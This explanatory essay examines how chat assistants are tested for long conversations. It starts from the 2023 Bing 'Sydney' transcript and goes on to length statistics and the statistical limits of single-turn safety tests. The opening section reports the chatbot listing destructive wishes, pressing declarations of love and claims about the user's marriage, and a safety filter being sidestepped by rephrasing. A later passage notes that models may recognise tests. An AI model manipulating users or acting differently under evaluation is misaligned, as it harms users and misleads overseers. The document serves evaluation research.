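# Testing chat assistants for long conversations when most conversations are short

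## The Bing conversation of February 2023 and the three claims Microsoft made about it

OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made chat assistants popular, and in February 2023 OpenAI's partner Microsoft added one to its search engine, Bing. Developers test chat assistants before release mostly with short exchanges, and most real conversations are also short, but some of the worst recorded failures came in conversations that ran for hours. An early and widely read case is the two-hour conversation that Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, had with the Bing chatbot on the night of 14 February 2023. The next day, Microsoft commented on it and made claims about long conversations that developers were still testing in 2026.

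### How a chat assistant produces a reply

A chat assistant runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from a huge body of text to predict which words come next. The model keeps no memory of its own between replies. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request for text as "independent and stateless", so the program has to send the earlier messages again to continue a conversation. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows*, the input at each step is the whole conversation so far plus the user's new message, and the reply then becomes part of the next input. The text that the model reads before it replies is its context.

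According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an April document on the company's safety work, Bing's context consisted of the user's new message, the recent conversation, the top web search results, and standing instructions that Microsoft called the metaprompt.

A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply. At the first turn, the model reads Microsoft's instructions, perhaps some search results, and one message. At the 44th turn, if the program passes in the full history, it also reads 43 earlier user messages and 43 of its own replies. Microsoft wrote only "recent" history, without saying how far back that went. The instructions now make up a much smaller share of the text, and an odd reply at turn 20 becomes part of the text the model continues from at turn 21.

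A session is one continuous conversation. It starts empty and ends when the user or the system begins a new one, which removes the old conversation from the context. In newer products, some information can carry over. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* describes notes that an assistant writes in one conversation and the program inserts at the start of the next.

### What Microsoft had tested

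Microsoft began pre-release testing, the search for faults before outside users get access, in the late summer of 2022. It started with GPT-4, the then-unreleased OpenAI model behind the new Bing. Red teams, which attack a system on purpose to learn how it can go wrong, tested the model by itself and then the Bing chat feature. Other testers looked for weaknesses without simulating attacks.

Much of this was stress testing. A stress test is a conversation meant to push the system towards failure. It can show that a failure is possible but gives little evidence of how often users will meet it in ordinary use. Microsoft made the same distinction, calling stress tests and red teaming "distinct from systematic measurement" of harms.

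Microsoft made its measurements on simulated conversations. Hanna Wallach, who led the research on harmful content for the chatbot, explained the method in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers with Hanna Wallach*. The team wrote question templates and filled in the blanks from word lists, so that each question targeted a particular harm, such as stereotyping an ethnic group. GPT-4 then graded the system's responses using guidelines that the team had adapted from those for human experts. A chatbot's declaration of love to a user does not fit easily under any of the harms that Microsoft's April document lists as targets of measurement, which are harmful content, statements that the search results do not support, and "jailbreaks", or prompts that get round the safeguards.

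Microsoft then began a limited release, giving the system to a restricted group under observation before general access. People joined a waitlist. A New York Times article that SupplyChainBrain reposted put the first group at just a few thousand users. O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I.*, that more than a million people had tried the preview by 22 February. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, described the release as deliberately incremental so that the company could learn from early users. Roose was one of these users, so his conversation was part of a test, though not one that Microsoft had scripted.

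### What Roose asked, and how the replies changed

*A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) is the source for the conversation. The New York Times published it on 16 February with the full transcript, which is 61 turns long.

The first 14 turns are mild. Roose asked for the chatbot's code name and its operating rules, which it declined to show, and then asked what ability it would like to have and what caused it stress. At turn 15 Roose brought up the "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the personality that people hide and repress, and asked what the chatbot's was like. The chatbot summarised Jung from web results and added that a chat mode probably had no shadow self. At turn 16 Roose asked again, telling it to try to "tap into that feeling" and be "as unfiltered as possible". The chatbot first cautioned that this was only an experiment, then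 listed wishes to be free of the Bing team, to be powerful and to be alive.

Roose kept asking which destructive acts would satisfy the shadow self. Three times in the conversation, a safety filter replaced a reply with a stock message. After the first time, Roose rephrased the question as a pure hypothetical and got a list that stayed on the screen, including hacking websites and spreading misinformation. When the chatbot's replies included requests to change the topic, Roose asked it "as a friend" to keep going, and the next reply described this as "pushy or manipulative". Roose and the chatbot exchanged apologies, and Roose then asked a series of questions about the engineers who had built the system.

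Roose recalled that the focus changed after about an hour, and the transcript shows the shift at turn 44. Roose wrote "i trust you and i like you!" at turn 42 and then asked for a secret that the chatbot had never told anyone. The chatbot replied that it was really Sydney, the code name Microsoft had used during development, and told him "I'm in love with you".

From there Roose mostly tried to change the subject. At turns 50, 52, 56 and 58 he proposed other topics, including films and programming languages, and each time the chatbot returned to love. In two replies it claimed that his marriage was unhappy. It ended all thirteen replies from turn 46 to turn 58 by asking whether he believed, trusted and liked it. At turn 59 Roose asked for help with buying a garden rake, and the chatbot gave an ordinary, rather long answer about materials and handles. Two turns later it was declaring its love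 again.

In the article, Roose admits pushing the system "out of its comfort zone" to test its limits, and acknowledges that most people would use Bing for simpler things such as homework and shopping. Roose also suggests that the questions about dark fantasies may have made unhinged replies more likely. The transcript shows that the declaration of love was less sudden than the article's phrase "out of nowhere" suggests. Roose had not asked for love, but had just professed trust and affection and asked Bing for a secret.

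So the first part of the conversation was a stress test. The last third is harder to dismiss as one, because by then the user was trying to return to ordinary use. Except for the exchange about the rake, those attempts failed.

### What Microsoft answered

Roose interviewed Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, on Wednesday 15 February. Scott called the chat "part of the learning process" and "exactly the sort of conversation we need to be having", and said some things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". His only quoted remark about causes was general. He said that "the further you try to tease it down a hallucinatory path", the further such a model gets from "grounded reality".

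Roose paraphrases the three statements by Scott that matter most for testing. Scott said that the vast majority of users' interactions with the chatbot in testing were shorter and more focused than this one, that the chat's length and wide range may have contributed to the odd replies, and that the company might experiment with limiting conversation lengths. He also said he did not know why the chatbot had produced dark wishes or a confession of love. Because these are paraphrases, the hedges ("may have", "might") could be Scott's or Roose's. *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023), published in Fortune, repeats the quotations and the remark about limits, but it takes them from the same interview and so is not independent evidence.

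On the same Wednesday Microsoft published its own diagnosis, without mentioning Roose. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post on the first week of the preview, placed the trouble in "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions". In these, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or off its intended tone. The post offered two explanations:

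- Very long sessions can confuse the model about which question it is answering. Microsoft thought it might add a tool for refreshing the context or starting again.
- The model at times takes on the tone of the person writing to it. Microsoft thought this needed "a lot of prompting", so that most users would never see it, and was looking at giving users finer control.

Only the first of these is about length. A model that copies its user's tone could do so at turn 2 if the user starts out hostile or intimate. Roose's transcript fits the second explanation better. When Roose wrote that something was not fair, the model began its reply by agreeing that it was not fair either, and it repeated his "i trust you and i like you!" almost word for word. The transcript shows less sign that the model was confused about the question. Its reply about programming languages named Python, C++ and Java before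 it turned to the language of love.

Evidence available at the time counted against the threshold of 15. O'Brien's *Is Bing too belligerent?*, another Associated Press report, describes the chatbot turning defensive "after just a handful of questions" about its past mistakes. The worst of that episode, in which it compared the reporter to Hitler, did come in a long-running conversation. The subject may have set off the hostility and further turns may have made it worse, but one reporter's experience cannot establish that. The same report quotes Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, who called it "disingenuous" to treat the failures as a matter of tone when the chatbot sometimes defamed people.

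By April Microsoft had simplified its explanation and no longer mentioned the model's tendency to copy its user's tone. The company now attributed the repetitive and off-tone replies to "very long chat sessions", called the problem "conversational drift", and presented a limit on turns as the response.

### Frequency, cause and remedy

Microsoft's comments contain three claims, and they need different evidence.

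The first claim, Scott's, is that most interactions are shorter and more focused than Roose's. Counting conversations can settle this, and a company spokesperson soon said that 90% had fewer than 15 messages, as reported in Prakash (2023), *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, made a different claim, about how rare failures are. In WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023), he admitted that the company had not expected hours-long personal conversations, and called the bad cases "literally a handful of examples" among about a million testers. His number is weaker than the spokesperson's if it rests on the cases that people chose to publish, since others may have had similar conversations and told no one.

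Microsoft's second claim is that length and range contributed to the odd replies. Roose's transcript alone cannot show this, because the first dark reply came at turn 16, just past Microsoft's threshold, but also one turn after Roose raised the shadow self. To separate the effect of length from that of the topic, a tester could put the turn-16 question to a fresh session and run a separate session of 60 turns with only shopping questions. If the fresh session produced the dark wishes and the shopping session produced nothing odd, length would have had little to do with that reply.

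The third claim is that limiting the length of conversations may help. Microsoft acted on it within days. Oman Observer's *Microsoft to limit length of Bing chatbot conversations* reported a limit of five questions per session. O'Brien wrote on 22 February that the company had curbed the behaviour mostly by limiting length. But the chatbot had also begun to decline questions that it would have answered a week earlier. Because the two changes came at nearly the same time, the chatbot's calmer behaviour is weak evidence that either one worked.

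Any one of the claims can be true while the other two are false. Suppose nearly all conversations are short, but the odd replies depend only on what the user asks. Then the claim about frequency is true, but length does not cause the odd replies, and a limit does not help if users who reach it open a new session and ask the same things.

Most people on a companion app might talk for hours, with a model that gets worse as the context grows. Length would then be a cause of the problem even though long conversations are the norm. A limit on conversation length could still fail, because users might restore the long context by pasting the old conversation into the first message of the new session.

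For the remaining case, suppose again that long conversations are the norm, and that each reply has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a failure, whether it comes at turn 1 or turn 60. Length then has no effect on the model, but the chance of at least one failure in a session of *n* turns is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 5.8% for 60 turns and about 0.5% for five. A five-turn limit would still reduce failures because people would see fewer replies, provided that they stopped when it cut them off. Someone who went on to hold twelve five-turn sessions would again have about a 5.8% chance of seeing at least one failure.

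## Measuring what typical use looks like

Kevin Scott said that most people's chats with Bing were shorter than Roose's. A company can check a claim like that against its own logs, but the result depends on whether it counts conversations or replies. Almost all of a month's conversations can be short even though a fifth of the chatbot's replies come from very long ones.

### Choosing a unit and drawing a sample

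A developer can measure typical use by conversation, turn, time or user. Counting conversations shows how often a chat turns out long. Counting turns shows how often the model replies with a long history in its context, which matters more if replies get worse as the context grows. Counting users shows how many people ever have a conversation in the long tail, the small share that run far longer than the rest.

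Duration is useful for comparing typed and spoken chats. Someone typing may put several questions into one message, while someone speaking asks them one at a time, so message counts would make spoken chats look longer than they are. For this reason, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, measured total use by duration.

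The developer then draws a random sample from the logs of a stated period. To measure conversation length, the developer has to sample conversations, not messages. Sampling messages would pick a 100-turn conversation 50 times as often as a two-turn one, making the measured lengths far too high.

The next step is to describe the whole spread of lengths, using the median and the 90th and 99th percentiles. The median is the length of the middle conversation when they are sorted by length. Ninety per cent of conversations are no longer than the 90th percentile, and 99% are no longer than the 99th. The mean is a poor guide by itself because a few very long conversations can pull it well above the length of most conversations. Finally, the developer should state who and what is missing from the sample. Most published data leaves out a good deal.

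### An invented example

Suppose a developer samples 1,000 conversations and finds only four lengths. The numbers are invented, but a distribution with many short conversations and a few very long ones is common.

| Turns per conversation | Conversations | Total turns | Share of all turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 700 | 1,400 | 30% |
| 6 | 250 | 1,500 | 32% |
| 20 | 40 | 800 | 17% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 21% |

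The median conversation in the sample of 1,000 has 2 turns, and the mean is 4.7. The 90th percentile is 6 turns and the 99th is 20, since 990 of the conversations have 20 turns or fewer. The 99th percentile doesn't reflect the other ten, which have 100 turns each, so a developer who cares about them also has to report the longest lengths.

The ten 100-turn conversations are 1% of the sample but contain 1,000 of its 4,700 turns, or 21%. Each has 90 replies after the tenth turn, and each 20-turn conversation has 10. Together, that makes 1,300 late replies, or 28% of all replies. Only 1,000 replies, or 21%, are first replies, with no earlier conversation in the context.

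### Public data on general assistants

When Microsoft announced its limit on Bing conversations in February 2023, it reported that the vast majority of preview users found their answers within 5 turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The first figure is in turns and the second is in messages. Fifty messages would be 25 turns if the company counted both sides, and 50 turns if it counted only the user's. The spokesperson's figure from the same month, 90% of conversations under 15 messages, is ambiguous in the same way. If both message figures cover both sides, 90% of conversations had at most seven turns and about 1% had 25 or more. Roose's 61 turns would then be 122 messages, well above the 50-message threshold for the longest 1%. "Found their answers within 5 turns" also doesn't quite measure conversation length, since a person can get an answer and keep talking.

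*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) is the best-documented public collection. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models if they agreed to have their chats published. Each logged request contained the whole conversation up to that point, so the researchers could join turns into conversations by matching the earlier text, IP address and browser details. The collection has just over a million conversations, with a mean of 2.54 turns. About 41% had more than one turn, so the median was 1, and 3.7% ran beyond 10 turns.

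These percentages imply that conversations with at least 11 turns held between 16% and about 47% of all turns. Of every 100 conversations, 3.7 were that long, so together they held at least 41 of roughly 254 turns, or 16%. Their share would be highest, at about 47%, if every conversation of 2 to 10 turns had only 2.

The average number of turns has fallen as the collection has grown. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists a larger release of WildChat with 3.2 million conversations and a mean of only 1.61 turns. People may have changed how they used the service, or different people may have started using it, but we can't tell which from the totals.

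In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used WildChat as a source of real conversation openings for testing new models. About 67% of the conversations in their subsample had two user turns or fewer, and 3% of samples, possibly overlapping with that 67%, consisted of a single message that only greeted the model. The 67% figure describes WildChat, not ChatGPT's own traffic in 2026. Sheahan and Carroll note that the chats are two to three years old and contain little agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps.

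WildChat's users were also an unusual group. Ai2, the research institute that hosts the dataset, notes that the service mostly attracted developers and people connected to IT because it ran on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Ai2 adds that anonymity may have influenced what people talked about. The dataset also leaves out anyone who would not agree to publication.

Yan and colleagues avoided the consent form by collecting conversations after the fact. They searched the Internet Archive for links to chats that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had made public, and gathered 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025. The mean length was 4.62 turns and the median was 2, though a few outliers had hundreds of turns. ChatGPT had the highest mean, at 5.28 turns. Perplexity, which people use mostly for search, had the lowest, at 1.41. Claude's mean of 4.49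 is based on only 946 conversations.

Those conversations are longer than WildChat's, but people share chats they think are worth showing. They probably never share a two-line exchange about a recipe or a conversation they find embarrassing, so the collection could overstate the typical length and still miss some of the longest and most personal conversations.

The counting method can change an average as much as the choice of product. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how users react to answers, so they counted only replies that the user went on to answer, which excludes one-turn conversations. The remaining conversations average 3.3 such replies in WildChat and 6.9 in the shared chats. Biswas and Lin also kept only English conversations, which may explain part of the difference. If 3.3 and 1.61 were quoted together without their definitions, they would seem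 to describe two different populations of users.

### Work tools and companion apps

Public averages for general assistants do not apply to products built for one kind of use. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports on 4,000 real conversations with a company's automated customer service agent. The median was three user turns, 24.3% had only one, and the 95th percentile was 10. A developer of such an agent would be right to treat a 30-turn conversation as rare.

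Long conversations are ordinary in data analysis. *I Need to Find That One Chart* (2026), a study of how data workers use assistants, found a mean of 29.5 turns per session, more than ten times the WildChat average. On average, 22 of those turns involved code. The user asks for a chart, sees a fault in it, asks for a correction, then breaks the numbers down another way. This is normal use, but by turn 25 the context contains a lot of code and tables.

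Conversations are longer still on companion apps, where people talk to a chatbot as a friend or partner. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts donated by users of two such apps. The median transcript had 32 turns on Character.AI and 30 on Replika, but the means were 64 and 564. A few very long transcripts account for most of the Replika text, so Chu and colleagues based their conversation-level analysis on the 47 transcripts rather than the 26,000 turns.

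Neither median is comparable to WildChat's without some correction. Chu and colleagues label the user's and the chatbot's turns separately, so their 32 turns are probably about 16 exchanges. They also cut 553 donations to 145 by removing role-play unrelated to the user's real identity and transcripts too short to be meaningful. Removing the short transcripts raises the median. The 47 Replika transcripts came from 45 people, so each may be closer to the history of a whole relationship than to one sitting.

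### What the companies have published

There seems to be no public figure from 2025 or 2026 for the median, 90th percentile or 99th percentile conversation length on ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot (the successor to Bing's chatbot). The companies have published large studies of what people talk about, but these do not give those figures.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified about 1.1 million sampled conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 by topic and purpose. The sample excluded users who had opted out of model training, gave their age as under 18 or were not logged in, along with deleted conversations, closed or banned accounts, and business and education plans. Several of these exclusions could affect how well the sample represents rare kinds of conversation. Teenagers may chat differently from adults, and people may be more likely to delete a conversation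 that became strange.

The sampling method also affects how common each use appears. Chatterji and colleagues took one message from each sampled conversation, so a 2-turn chat and a 200-turn chat counted equally. Only 1.9% of the sampled messages were about relationships and personal reflection. If such conversations tend to be longer than others, their share of all messages people send to ChatGPT would be higher.

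Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes a still larger sample of about 4.46 million Claude conversations from two weeks of April 2025. The researchers used length mainly as a cut-off, looking for changes in a user's mood only when the user had sent at least six messages.

Anthropic could publish a distribution of conversation lengths without much new work. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), outside researchers can have the company's analysis tool count the user's messages in each conversation. In a pilot, the tool analysed about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations each for a Stanford group and an Oxford group, all from April and May 2026. The pilot covered free and individual paid plans but no team, enterprise or developer traffic. To protect privacy, the tool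 drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, which could remove the rare, extreme lengths that a safety researcher wants to see.

### From conversations to people

Even if only 1% of conversations are long, a regular user will probably have one within a year. In the invented example, a person who has 20 conversations a month, each with an independent 1% chance of reaching 100 turns, has a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, chance of at least one such conversation that month. Over a year of 240 conversations, the chance is about 91%.

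It is unrealistic to assume that long conversations occur independently, because some users have many more of them than others. In a month when 1,000 people have 20 conversations each, 200 of the 20,000 conversations might be long. If those 200 were spread by chance, about 180 people would have at least one. If 20 people had ten each, only 2% of users would have any, but those users would average one every three days. A log without user identifiers would look the same in both cases.

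The limited evidence suggests that a small share of users account for much of the use. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), which draws on chat histories from Character.AI and Replika, reports a mean of 439 turns per user and a median of 47. Among the 63 people whose records had usable times, the mean number of sessions was 27.6 and the median was 2. Half of them had barely tried the app, while a few had come back hundreds of times or talked far more than everyone else.

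ChatGPT use shows a similar pattern. Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for signs of emotional involvement, such as pet names and expressions of affection, in the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most users showed most of these signs in less than 1% of their conversations, if at all. The tenth of users who showed them most often did so regularly, and a small number of people did so in more than half of their conversations. The classifiers measured emotional content rather than length, but hours-long conversations seem most likely in this kind of use.

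The study also included a trial in which 981 people were told to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Most stayed close to the minimum, and a small group went far beyond it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a separate paper on the trial, reports averages of 4.35 minutes a day for people who typed and 6.16 for those who spoke to a voice with a more engaging personality. Because the researchers paid participants and set them a daily task, these figures don't show how long people ordinarily use ChatGPT. The small group's heavy use is harder to attribute to the study's design, since the instructions didn't require it.

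Anthropic's data on emotional conversations is weak evidence against clustering. Anthropic found no more than 1.15 conversations per user in any of its emotional categories, but a small random sample of conversations will seldom catch the same person twice, even if that person talks to Claude every night. Anthropic itself says that heavy users may exist but do not drive its results. To measure clustering, a developer has to sample users first and then look at all of each user's conversations.

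### When a small share is a large number

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives initial estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by the end of July 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues, and roughly 800 million by October. At 800 million users, these small percentages amount to about 560,000 people and 1.2 million people a week.

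These estimates measure distress rather than conversation length, since someone can mention suicide in the first message of a two-turn conversation. They also aren't failure rates, because ChatGPT may have answered well.

OpenAI warns that small changes in measurement can greatly change such numbers. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If a detector wrongly flagged 5 users in every 10,000, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, which is most of the 0.07% estimate for psychosis and mania.

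The result also depends on the unit. Counted by message, the rate for psychosis or mania is 0.01%, a seventh of the rate by user. A user counts once for the week no matter how many of their messages show signs, while the many ordinary messages lower the message rate. Chatterji and colleagues put traffic in July 2025 at 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 per user. If that average held in October, there would be roughly four flagged messages for each flagged user, or between two and six allowing for the rounding of 0.01%. Flagged users therefore seem to send more than one such message a week, but these figures aren't enough to tell whether the messages fall within one conversation or across several.

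Small rates per conversation also become large numbers when a chatbot is widely used. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses 1.5 million Claude.ai interactions from one week of December 2025, looking for conversations that could distort a person's view of reality or weaken their independent judgement. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, it estimates that about 76,000 a day would have severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and that the user would be severely vulnerable in 300,000. The 100 million is an assumption, so the underlying rates, 0.076% and 0.3%, are more reliable than the daily totals.

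Long conversations can also inflate a prevalence figure. In their trial, Phang and colleagues counted a conversation as showing a sign if the classifier flagged any message in it, and they warned that this leads to more false positives in long conversations. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of messages, independently of one another, it would wrongly flag 2% of two-message conversations and 63% of 100-message ones. The behaviour would then appear to rise steeply with conversation length even if it never happened.

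### Caps, early users and conversations with no clear end

A conversation cap, a fixed limit on the length of a session, hides how long sessions would run without it. *Screen Before You Serve* generated 1,000 test chats with simulated customers and a limit of eight user turns, and 25.2% of the chats had exactly eight. A cluster like this at the limit is the sign of a cap. The simulated chats had a median of six turns, compared with three for the real ones, but none reached the real chats' 95th percentile of 10.

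After Bing limited sessions to five turns, Microsoft could no longer tell from its logs how many people would have continued to turn 25. A discussion that someone continued across several sessions would appear as several short conversations. Microsoft's 1% figure is valuable partly because it predates the limit.

It also describes only the preview's first users, who may not have been typical. A length distribution from one year's users is weak evidence about the next year's, because both the users and what they use the assistant for can change. Chatterji and colleagues found that people who signed up for ChatGPT earlier have consistently sent more messages per day than those who came later. In the first few months, about 80% of active users with a recognisably gendered first name had a typically masculine one, and by June 2025 the share was 48%. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to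 73% of the total in the year to June 2025.

Length also depends on where a conversation ends, and products increasingly make that point unclear. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) tracks households' visits to ChatGPT and starts a new session when someone reloads the same conversation after more than an hour, so a session is closer to a sitting. When a household opened another conversation in between, it returned to the first after a median of 82 minutes, so many returns fall close to the one-hour cutoff. Moving the cutoff changes the number of sessions but not the number of conversations, which is 263,008. *Mitigating the Carbon Footprint of Chatbots as Consumers* (2025) found some pauses of several days within a single conversation.

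Sixty turns in one night, as in Roose's case, count the same as sixty turns over a month, but they are a different experience for the person, and the difference may be large. Pauses between turns need not affect the model, since the program can send it the same earlier text after a minute or a week.

Conversations in companion apps may have no natural beginning or end. *RealCompanion* (2026) describes an app in which each user keeps one lasting friendship with a chatbot. The chatbot spoke first on 217 of 430 active days, and the user did on 207. Counting the whole relationship as one conversation would give a much longer median length than counting each day as a new one.

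When a memory feature carries over notes from earlier sessions, the context is no longer empty at the start of turn 1. Compaction shortens the context by replacing the older part of a long conversation with a summary so that the conversation can continue. At turn 300, the model may be reading only a page of summary and the last 20 turns. A developer who wants to know whether long contexts cause trouble should therefore log, for every reply, the turn number, how much text the model read, and how much of that text was summary or stored notes.

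## What tests built from short exchanges can and cannot show

A single-turn test sends a model one prompt and grades one reply. Many real conversations are also that short, but others continue, so first replies make up only about 39% of all replies in the original WildChat collection and about 62% in the larger release. A developer who tests only first replies therefore covers the start of every conversation but only about 40% to 60% of the model's replies.

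### How a single-turn test works

The developer collects a fixed set of prompts and sends each one to the new model in an empty session. A grader, usually another language model with written criteria, marks each reply as a pass or a failure. The developer then compares the new model's failure rate with the previous model's rate on the same prompts.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety document published with the model in September, includes a typical test built from short exchanges. Anthropic sent the model clearly harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and measured the share of replies that did not help with the harm. Without standing instructions, Fable 5.1 scored 94.67%, compared with 96.34% for the previous release, Claude Opus 5. The failure rate rose by almost half, from 3.66% to 5.33%.

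Because the prompts were sorted by policy area, Anthropic could trace most of the drop to illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one case it would not name a dose but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades this test strictly, and many of the failing replies discouraged drug use. The score was 99.53% with the standing instructions of Claude.ai, the company's consumer app.

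A model could get a perfect score on a test of harmful requests by refusing everything. To catch that, Anthropic runs a second set of prompts that touch on sensitive subjects but should be answered. Without standing instructions, Fable 5.1 refused 0% of them.

Few users send clearly harmful requests, so the 5.33% does not estimate how often Claude fails in ordinary use. OpenAI builds its main safety test from real conversations that its earlier models handled badly, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI introduced this harder test because recent models were passing nearly all of the older one, which made it useless for comparing them.

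### Why developers keep tests short

A 50-turn conversation takes more computation to test than 50 single-turn exchanges. The model processes the whole conversation again before each reply, so over 50 turns it processes 1,275 user messages, counting repeats, and 1,225 of its own replies, compared with 50 user messages in the single-turn tests. Reusing the processing from earlier turns saves some of this computation, but the 50 replies in a conversation also depend on one another, so they are weaker evidence than 50 separate tests.

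Short tests are also easier to repeat. Two models can receive the same first message, but a natural second message depends on the model's reply. If the tester fixes all the user's messages in advance, the third may make no sense after the second reply. If another model plays the user, each model under test gets a different conversation.

Longer conversations are also harder to grade. *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models support people in crisis, had clinicians grade conversations and measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.64 when the clinicians graded only the last reply against a detailed list of criteria, but about 0.03 when they labelled the same conversations turn by turn, and the researchers withdrew their attempt to measure how replies got worse from one turn to the next.

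There are too many possible conversations to test them all. If a user can continue in ten different ways at each turn, there are 100,000 possible five-turn conversations and ten billion possible ten-turn ones, before counting differences in the model's replies.

### What short tests are good at

Short tests find common faults quickly. According to Kaur (2026) in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, if a model fails on 1% of prompts of some kind, 299 of those prompts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. AdvBench, a public set of harmful prompts, has 520. A developer can run a set of that size on every version of a model during training and find out the same day that a change has made something worse.

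Some evidence also suggests that grading a single reply is enough for forecasting. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to predict how often OpenAI's new models would misbehave after release. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns instead of one did not meaningfully improve their estimates. But they had the new model write the next reply in real conversations, some of which already had several turns, so their result supports grading one reply at a time but not starting every test from an empty session.

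Williams and colleagues are more critical of the usual pre-release tests, arguing that these cover too few kinds of use, rely on prompts chosen because they cause trouble, and are often recognisable as tests, which may change how the model behaves.

### Reading a clean result

A model that passes every test may still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

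| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million similar replies |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be much lower than this limit, but 3,000 tests without a failure cannot rule out a rate of 0.1%. ChatGPT's users were sending 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. If all of those messages were of the tested kind, a 0.1% failure rate would mean 18 million failures a week.

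A clean result on a few hundred prompts is good evidence about common failures but almost no evidence about rare ones. Kaur compares how much such a result should change someone's mind in each case. Suppose a developer thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, and the model then passes 520 tests. By Kaur's formula, the probability of the higher rate drops from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers that probability only to about 44%.

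The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) used 9,000 replies per model, 100 for each of 90 prompts. If a model passed all 9,000, the rule would put the upper limit on its failure rate at 0.03%. That would be right for those 90 prompts, but a developer also wants to know about other prompts. If each prompt either always passes or always fails, the 9,000 replies count as only 90 independent tests, and the limit for similar prompts is about 3.3%.

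Repeating a prompt is still useful, because the same prompt can pass once and fail the next time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures in about 5.5% of replies even when the setting that controls randomness was zero, and concluded that testing each prompt once underestimates the risk. A single try can easily miss a problem with a particular prompt, since one that fails 5% of the time will pass 95% of the time. But over a large set of prompts, one try each still gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate.

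A weak grader raises the limit. If it detects only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. The limit can't be calculated without *n*. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% with no sample size or rounding rule may not mean there were no failures. Anthropic's table of refusals, which lists the 0% for Fable 5.1, does not give the number of prompts.

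The limit applies only to the kind of exchange the developer sampled. In the invented sample of 1,000 conversations used earlier, 1,300 of the 4,700 replies come after the tenth turn. Suppose a model never fails in the first ten turns and fails 1% of the time after that. Users would see about 13 failures in 4,700 replies, or 0.28%. The developer could run three million single-turn tests without finding a failure, but 3,000 replies drawn at random from real traffic would include about 830 from after the tenth turn, and about eight of those would be failures.

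Tests that never reach turn 50 put no upper limit on the failure rate at turn 50, however many are run. A developer can apply a limit from short tests to later turns only by assuming that the failure rate stays constant as the conversation grows, and cannot check that assumption with single-turn tests.

### Whether short tests put models in the right order

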